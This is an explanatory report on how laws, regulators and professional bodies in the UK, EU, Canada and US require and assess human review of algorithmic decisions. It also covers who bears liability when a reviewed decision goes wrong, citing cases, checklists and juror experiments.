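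Two people who apply for the same job can therefore be subject to different rules. The manager weighs the successful candidate's score and answers, so that decision is a human one. The rejected candidate gets an automated decision and is entitled to the legal safeguards, but the employer probably doesn't offer these because it believes a manager decided.

The ICO lets employers either make sure a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, or accept that some decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. In its example of meaningful involvement, a recruiter goes through all the scores and answers, considers other evidence such as CVs, and decides about each person.

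Suppose 240 of 400 candidates are red. Reading each red application for five minutes would take 20 hours. If the employer instead automates these rejections and 5% of the rejected candidates ask for a human review, the 12 reviews would take four hours at 20 minutes each.

The second option takes less work and is more honest than glancing at 240 applications, but it helps only candidates who ask for a review. Many with a good case won't ask, because rejected candidates can't easily tell whether their score was wrong. The employer should also read a random sample of the red applications to estimate how many good candidates the tool rejects. This sample would not satisfy the legal test, but it would be better evidence about the tool than the requests for review.

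The ICO picked the employers it spoke with, so its findings don't show how common the problem is. In a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and human resources staff by Zinc, a background-check company, 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's costs and benefits, cites a government survey in which 1% of businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of the large ones, reported using automated decision-making in 2024.

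The ICO's assessment attributes the low figures to the many systems that "retain a level of human involvement". Its own recruitment findings suggest the figures may also be low because employers don't realise their decisions are automated. According to the assessment, 84% of organisations using AI say they check its output, but a manager who only glances at each candidate rated red could truthfully say this too.

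### Two checklists

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, published a more practical list in May 2026. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* includes several measures that the laws leave out:

- a maximum workload for each reviewer on each shift, with no other tasks during reviews;
- regular tests of how well staff decide without the tool;
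- deliberately inserted anomalies, with a record of how accurately and quickly staff respond;
- an audit of a set share of logged decisions, such as 10%, covering both positive and negative outcomes.

It also recommends that two people independently check decisions with major consequences, and that staff be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The organisation should also reconsider its oversight arrangements when the software changes.

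The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and is not law. The EDPS states that it did not design the checklist for formally assessing compliance. Employers and hospitals can use it, but no regulator can fine them just for not meeting an item on it.

Most of these measures fit the evidence well, especially the limits on workload and the inserted anomalies, which are a form of seeded error. The example of a 10% audit is less helpful, because a sample's precision depends mainly on its size. An office that makes 100 decisions a month would check only ten, too few to learn much, while one that makes 100,000 would check 10,000, far more than it needs.

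The EDPS also advises against launching a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. This advice makes more sense for a tool that is supposed to give the right answer in every case than for one that flags cases for investigation, where staff may have to reject many false alarms even when the tool is useful.

*Human review*, part of the audit toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists ways to meet the regulator's expectations. These include giving reviewers a manageable caseload, writing a test plan with a sampling method and target accuracy rates, and reporting the results to senior management. Reviewers should also be independent and able to influence senior decisions. A separate list of options includes "mystery shopping", in which reviewers are deliberately given misleading information to check that their input is meaningful, and a plan for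 working manually if the system fails.

This toolkit isn't law either, but an organisation that ignored it might struggle to persuade the ICO that its reviews were meaningful. One item is for organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. On its own, that would repeat the fault in the Home Office's immigration tool, where rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it. Another item avoids this problem by having organisations log what reviewers considered in reaching their final decisions, whether or not they agreed with the tool.

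### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, binds federal departments but not companies or provincial governments. It covers software that assists an official's judgement as well as software that replaces it, so a department can't avoid the directive by adding a reviewer. Before using a system, the department must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The questionnaire places the system at one of four impact levels.

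At the two lower levels, where any effects are likely to be reversible and short-lived, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At the two upper levels, where effects are hard or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also test their systems, train staff and give people a way to challenge decisions. Outside or independent experts must review systems above the lowest level.

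The directive ties human review to the stakes, which reserves reviewers' time for the cases that matter most. But this approach depends on human review making serious decisions safer. If reviewers make the tool's decisions worse, as most of the bail judges did, the directive would require them in the cases where their mistakes do the most harm.

The United States has no general federal law that gives people a right to human review of a company's automated decision. Federal agencies must follow separate rules, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. These rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a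 year to comply or stop using the system, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

State rules vary. California's privacy regulator completed rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions in areas such as lending, housing and employment. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Covered businesses must tell people about the technology beforehand, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

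California's test is close to the UK's, and both make it hard to avoid the rules by using a token reviewer. But New York City's rules on hiring tools exempt an employer that gives the score no more weight than other factors, even if no one reviews the score properly.

Some states have narrower rules. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to decide that an insurer should refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants and workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, but it does not require a person to review the output. An employer operating in several states may therefore need a human decision in one, an audit in another and only a notice in a third.

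### Ben Green's criticism

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on how people should oversee algorithms in government. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials were free to depart from the algorithm's output, and others demanded meaningful human input. Green argued that all of them depend on people to judge an algorithm's outputs and correct its mistakes, which, according to the research, people can't do reliably.

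Green argues that such policies can therefore do harm because they make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency that wants to use a doubtful risk score can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If the official then misses an error, the agency and the supplier can blame the official.

Green proposed putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then examine the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. Under such a rule, the Home Office would have had to show, before introducing its immigration tool, that officials notice and reject wrong recommendations, rather than just say that they are free to do so.

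The Colorado trial suggests that people sometimes match a tool or improve on it, so a blanket claim that human oversight fails is too strong. This does little to weaken the proposal, because an agency whose staff do well could show that they do.

A more practical objection is that agencies can't provide the evidence until they have tried the tool, and a long approval process could keep a worse method in place. Nobody asks an agency to prove that its unaided staff make good decisions. Agencies can get much of this evidence from silent trials and old cases with known outcomes, but a small council may not have enough cases to detect a modest difference. Several councils could pool their tests, or a regulator could allow a limited pilot and require results before agencies use the tool more widely.

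Human review also has purposes that Green's evidence on catching errors doesn't address. Someone who contests a decision can bring information that neither the tool nor the first official had, such as payslips that disprove a welfare debt. This supports a right to human intervention after an automated decision, but not a routine check of every case by officials who have only the information the tool used.

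*Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Johann Laux, 2023) proposes designing institutions on the assumption that human overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. For example, overseers would have to justify their decisions, and some decisions would need more than one person. This is a reasonable answer to bad incentives, but it is less convincing for errors that reviewers can't see, since several people with the same incomplete file may all agree with the tool.

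The rules have become more specific since Green wrote, but they still mostly describe the reviewer's position rather than the results of the review. Canada's published assessments come closest to Green's first step, though departments don't have to get public approval or prove that their reviewers catch errors. A regulator could ask for that proof without adopting Green's whole proposal. For instance, to test the hiring manager who glances at red candidates, an employer could mark 20 well-qualified test applications red and count how many times the manager overrides the rating.

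## What do professional bodies require, and who answers for a wrong decision?

Professional bodies mostly ask members to understand the tools they use and check the output. They say little about keeping the ability to work without them. Surveyors have some of the most detailed binding rules, while doctors and social workers mainly have advice. When a decision goes wrong, the person who signed it is usually the easiest to blame, even if someone else chose the tool and set the workload.

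### Surveying

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members value property and inspect buildings, published *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) in September 2025. The standard has bound RICS members and the firms RICS regulates since 9 March 2026. It covers AI outputs with a "material impact" on the service, such as a summary that a surveyor relies on in a report, or a recommendation about where to check a building for a fault.

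The surveyor must decide in writing whether such an output is reliable. The record must state any assumptions, each concern and the reason for it, whether anything could reduce the concern, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. A named, qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise the decision and accept responsibility for using the output.

Surveyors must write this record whether they accept or reject the output, which avoids the main fault of the Home Office's immigration tool. But a surveyor who finds an output unusable must also explain this to the client in writing, so rejecting an output still takes slightly more work.

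For automated or high-volume work, RICS requires random samples of outputs at regular intervals instead of a written decision on each one, but it does not set a sample size. A firm could therefore follow the rule with samples too small to reveal errors reliably. If 5% of its automated valuations are wrong, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no errors, while a sample of 60 has about a 5% chance.

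Before using AI, firms must tell clients in writing when and why they will use it. The contract must explain how to contest its use, how to seek redress and whether the client can opt out. Before adopting a tool, a firm must record why AI is the best option for the task. It must train staff at least once a year, update a risk register every quarter, and ask the supplier about its training data and how much liability it accepts. If the supplier won't answer, the firm must record the risk but may still buy the tool.

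### Medicine

The British Society of Echocardiography represents people who carry out ultrasound scans of the heart. Its position statement, *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026), advises clinicians to keep full oversight of AI measurements and remain accountable for every one that goes into a patient's record. They do not need to tell each patient about a tool that helps with routine measurements, but they may need to be more explicit if the tool influences diagnosis or treatment.

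Bennett and colleagues also warn about deskilling. Their main remedy is education in data, interpreting AI models and quality assurance, none of which gives clinicians practice at measuring a heart unaided. The patients they consulted wanted staff to keep the same training and competence as before, in case the tool is wrong or unavailable.

The European Society for Organ Transplantation comes closer to what those patients asked for. In *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), its working group suggests periodic "AI-off" practice to preserve independent reasoning. But the suggestion appears only in the discussion, not in the paper's five recommendations, and the group doesn't say how often to practise or how to test the result. On competence, the group recommends that professionals understand what a tool is for, which data and patients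 its developers used, and where it is weak.

Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand gave similar advice in a January 2024 joint statement on developing, buying, installing and monitoring AI tools. None of these documents is a licensing rule. A specialist society can't remove a doctor from the medical register, but a medical regulator or a court may treat its advice as evidence of what a competent doctor would do.

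### Law

Bodies that regulate lawyers have mostly applied existing duties to new software. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, says that lawyers who use generative AI need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and can't do. How much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a smaller set of contracts may not have to read every contract it later summarises. The opinion is advisory, because the states make the binding rules.

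Colorado's Supreme Court changed its rules for lawyers on 8 January 2026, with immediate effect. According to the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Rule Change 2026(02)* (2026), technology does not reduce lawyers' responsibilities or their duty to exercise independent judgement, and they may face discipline if their use of it leads to a breach. The court put this in the introduction and comments and left the text of the competence rule unchanged. Alabama's bar took the same approach in an opinion that creates no new duties, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

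The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would go further, requiring lawyers to verify that every authority they cite to a court exists and is not taken out of context. Managing lawyers would have to make reasonable efforts to set internal policies on AI. The bar took comments on the proposals until 6 August 2026.

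In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, proposed in February 2026 that lawyers declare that they did not use AI to prepare witness statements for trial. Other documents would need no declaration as long as they name the lawyer who takes responsibility, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*. The council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) exempts administrative uses such as transcription and spell checking. These proposals are interim, and the council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents* page still listed no final report in mid-November.

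### Social work and policing

The British Association of Social Workers (BASW) issued *Generative AI and Social Work* in March 2025 as initial guidance. It tells social workers to check outputs in proportion to the importance of the task, so recommendations drawn from assessment notes need more scrutiny than the minutes of a routine meeting. It also says employers should name a senior practice lead, should not expect staff to use a tool without training, and should not use any time saved as a reason to raise caseloads or cut posts.

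This guidance covers only generative AI. A social worker using a risk score like Allegheny County's would find nothing in it about thresholds or false alarms. BASW is a membership body and has asked the regulator, Social Work England, for clear rules. Social Work England commissioned two research projects in 2025, according to *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*. In the United States, the Moritz Center for Societal Impact (2026) surveyed 1,179 social workers and concluded that AI is rapidly becoming routine in their work while clear guidance on ethical use is scarce.

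The College of Policing's 2022 guidance for police in England and Wales covers live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passing faces and flag possible matches with a watch list. Under the guidance, an officer decides whether to approach a flagged person, and a senior officer authorises each operation in writing. Police must have regard to the guidance but can depart from it for good reason. Chief constables also endorsed a national covenant on AI in 2023, but it consists of broad principles.

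### The five professions compared

| | Surveying | Medicine | Law | Social work | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding | Advice | General duties bind; most AI guidance advises | Advice | Police must have regard to it |
| Competence with the tool | Basic knowledge of how AI works and fails | Know its purpose, data and limits | Understand its benefits and risks | Training before use | Training for those who use it |
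| Checking outputs | Assess reliability; sample high-volume work | Clinician keeps oversight | Depends on the tool and task | In proportion to the task | Officer decides whether to act |
| Recording reasons | Written decision by a named surveyor | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Be able to show how a decision was reached | Written authority for each operation |
| Telling the client or patient | In writing, beforehand | Individually if it affects diagnosis or treatment | If it affects a significant decision, or the client asks | Give people enough information to choose | Public notices and signs |
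| Keeping unaided skill | Nothing | "AI-off" practice (transplantation only) | Nothing | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| Duties on the employer | Risk register, supplier checks, yearly training | Local approval of tools | Managers set policies and supervise | Training, practice lead, no higher caseloads | Impact assessments and published policies |

The row on unaided skill is nearly empty. BASW comes close by noting that writing things down helps a social worker understand a case, but it doesn't ask social workers to keep doing it. The row on recording reasons also has little in it. Police, for example, record why they are using the cameras, which is different from recording why an officer believed a particular match.

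Even the full rows rarely cover results. A surveyor can complete every form that RICS requires without anyone measuring how many bad outputs the surveyor catches. The legal duties on human review have the same weakness.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the person nearest to a system's failure can be blamed for it despite having had little control over the system, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

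One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator light led operators to think a valve had closed when it was stuck open, yet they received much of the blame. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed after the automation returned control to the pilots.

A later case shows that the person at the controls can be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had not supervised its drivers properly. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

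In medicine, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues make a related argument in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (2024). If a tool recommends a treatment and a doctor only has to approve it, the doctor can end up legally liable for the tool's mistakes, even though the doctor did not design the tool and often can't see how it reached its answer. This liability gives doctors another reason to make defensive choices, which Kourounis and colleagues also warn about.

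The Association for Business Psychology's *Beware Algorithmic Authority* (2026), an opinion piece, warns of the opposite problem, which it calls accountability drift. People feel that they are only following the system's recommendations, so nobody feels responsible. Both problems can occur in the same office. Before a failure, a reviewer may assume that the tool's builders have checked it, and afterwards managers may hold the reviewer responsible because the reviewer's name is on the file.

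### How English law divides liability

Few cases about harm from AI have reached the English courts. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), a statement on how existing law would apply. The statement isn't binding, but judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on other technologies.

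The statement applies the ordinary test of negligence: whether a professional showed the skill and care of a competent member of the profession. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes the statement's warning that a professional who fails to oversee a system's outputs "is likely to be found negligent". A professional can also be negligent for not using AI. The statement's examples include a solicitor who doesn't suggest an AI-assisted search of a huge set of documents, and a radiologist who ignores a tool that is good at finding tumours.

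Software is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that an employer is liable if an employee uses AI negligently. A hospital trust also owes its patients a duty that it cannot hand to anyone else, so it can't escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect. It may be able to recover the compensation from the developer afterwards, particularly if their contract provides for this.

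The patient's position is weakest when the doctor reasonably relied on a tool that turned out to be wrong. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the defence will argue that the claim fails because the doctor was not negligent. The patient could then try to sue the developer. The law on defective products makes this easier for a scanner with built-in AI than for a chatbot, because it probably doesn't cover software on its own. The Law Commission plans to review that law.

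Clyde & Co recommend that when clinicians consult a chatbot, they record why they used it, what they asked, how the answer applied to the patient and why they agreed. These notes would help in court, but they take time to write. In the Kenyan clinics, where the median consultation lasted 11 minutes, spending two minutes on them would take up nearly a fifth of the visit.

### How jurors judge doctors

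Two American experiments suggest that following a tool is often the legally safer choice for a doctor. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting unusual advice and giving standard care did not protect the doctor in a similar way.

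In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked participants to read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and to say whether they would side with the patient who was suing.

| | No AI | AI missed it too | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56% | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 65% | 64% | 79% |

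A radiologist who overrules a tool's correct flag runs a much greater risk in court than one who misses the same problem without a tool. But agreeing with a tool that also missed the problem gave no clear protection, because the difference between that and having no tool could easily be due to chance.

Jurors see only the flag that turned out to be right, not the dozens of false alarms the radiologist may have correctly dismissed that week. In the brain bleed case, participants sided with the patient less often when they also learned how frequently the AI's alarms were false. Recording a tool's local error rates can therefore protect a hospital's staff as well as its patients.

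Participants in both experiments read short descriptions and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case together. The experiments are better evidence of how people first react than of how often doctors will lose in court. But doctors who have heard about these results may become more reluctant to overrule a tool, whatever juries actually do.

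### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

Most early rulings against professionals involve lawyers who filed invented citations. A public database had recorded more than 1,300 cases of AI-fabricated material worldwide by early 2026, mostly in court filings, according to *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors professional judgement* (Sawhney, Storey and Bagust). In one construction dispute, an American contract appeals board struck out a party's entire brief.

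In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two such matters together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. In *Ayinde*, a trainee barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the authorities cited were fictitious. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court referred lawyers in both matters to their regulators. It also said guidance alone was not enough, and that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical steps. In future cases, judges would ask whether they had done so.

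These lawyers were not in a moral crumple zone, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in a minute or two, and a lawyer who doesn't has little excuse. A social worker can't look up whether a risk score of 16 is right, so judges should be careful about applying the reasoning in the citation cases to professionals who use scores, who may have had no practical way to find the error.

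Software suppliers may also have to answer for a wrong decision. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against people over 40 and other groups. A federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a supplier could be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the software had discriminated.

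### Who should answer?

The best argument for personal responsibility is that it makes people check. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from trusting the aid. Being accountable for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit. The benefit therefore depends on what people have to justify. A reviewer who must justify only slow work, for example, has a reason to approve everything quickly.

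Sawhney and colleagues also argue that a client pays for a named surveyor's opinion, instead of running the software directly, because the surveyor stands behind the advice. If the surveyor could blame the tool for every mistake, the surveyor's signature would be worth little. However, Sawhney and colleagues work for RICS, which has an interest in showing that clients still need its members.

Holding people personally responsible works less well when they can't find the error. A radiologist who fears punishment still has no extra time, and a caseworker still doesn't know that a record is five years out of date. Fear of punishment may also push staff towards the tool's answer, since the juror experiments suggest that overruling a correct tool looks worse than missing the same problem unaided. If a profession disciplines people for bad overrides but never for careless agreement, more of them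 will agree with the tool carelessly.

Employers control more of the causes of wrong decisions than individual staff do, including the caseload, and they can correct a fault for everyone at once. If an office gives reviewers three minutes for a check that takes twelve, disciplining one reviewer for a mistake doesn't give the next one more time. In Robodebt, the error was in the calculation itself, which no individual caseworker could have corrected for everyone.

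Suppliers know things that neither the reviewer nor the employer can easily find out, such as how the tool performs elsewhere and what changed in the latest version. They should answer for false claims about accuracy and for known faults they did not disclose. They are harder to hold responsible when a customer changes the threshold or ignores the instructions. The makers of general-purpose models are even further removed, and Whittaker reports that under English law they are unlikely to be liable for uses they could not foresee.

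A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each party could have known and changed. Suppose a welfare officer cuts off someone's benefit because the software wrongly flagged the case. If payslips in the file disproved the flag and the officer had time to read them, the officer should answer for the decision. If the officer had 60 other cases that morning, the manager who set the workload should answer for it. A supplier that had changed the software without telling anyone should bear much of the cost. More than one party can be at fault, and the person who lost the benefit should not have to work out who was before getting the money back.

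Professional bodies can't easily impose this division, because most have power only over their members. RICS is an exception, since it also regulates firms. The High Court has warned managing partners, who run legal practices and many of whom are lawyers. BASW can advise councils not to raise caseloads, but it can't discipline a council that does. It has still told social workers that accountability for using an output "ultimately sits with you".

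A regulator could reduce this imbalance by requiring its members to report in writing when they have too little time or information for a proper check, and by taking that report into account if a decision goes wrong. An employer that ignored the warning would find it harder to blame the reviewer. Members would still answer for errors they could have caught, and for failing to report conditions that made checking impossible.
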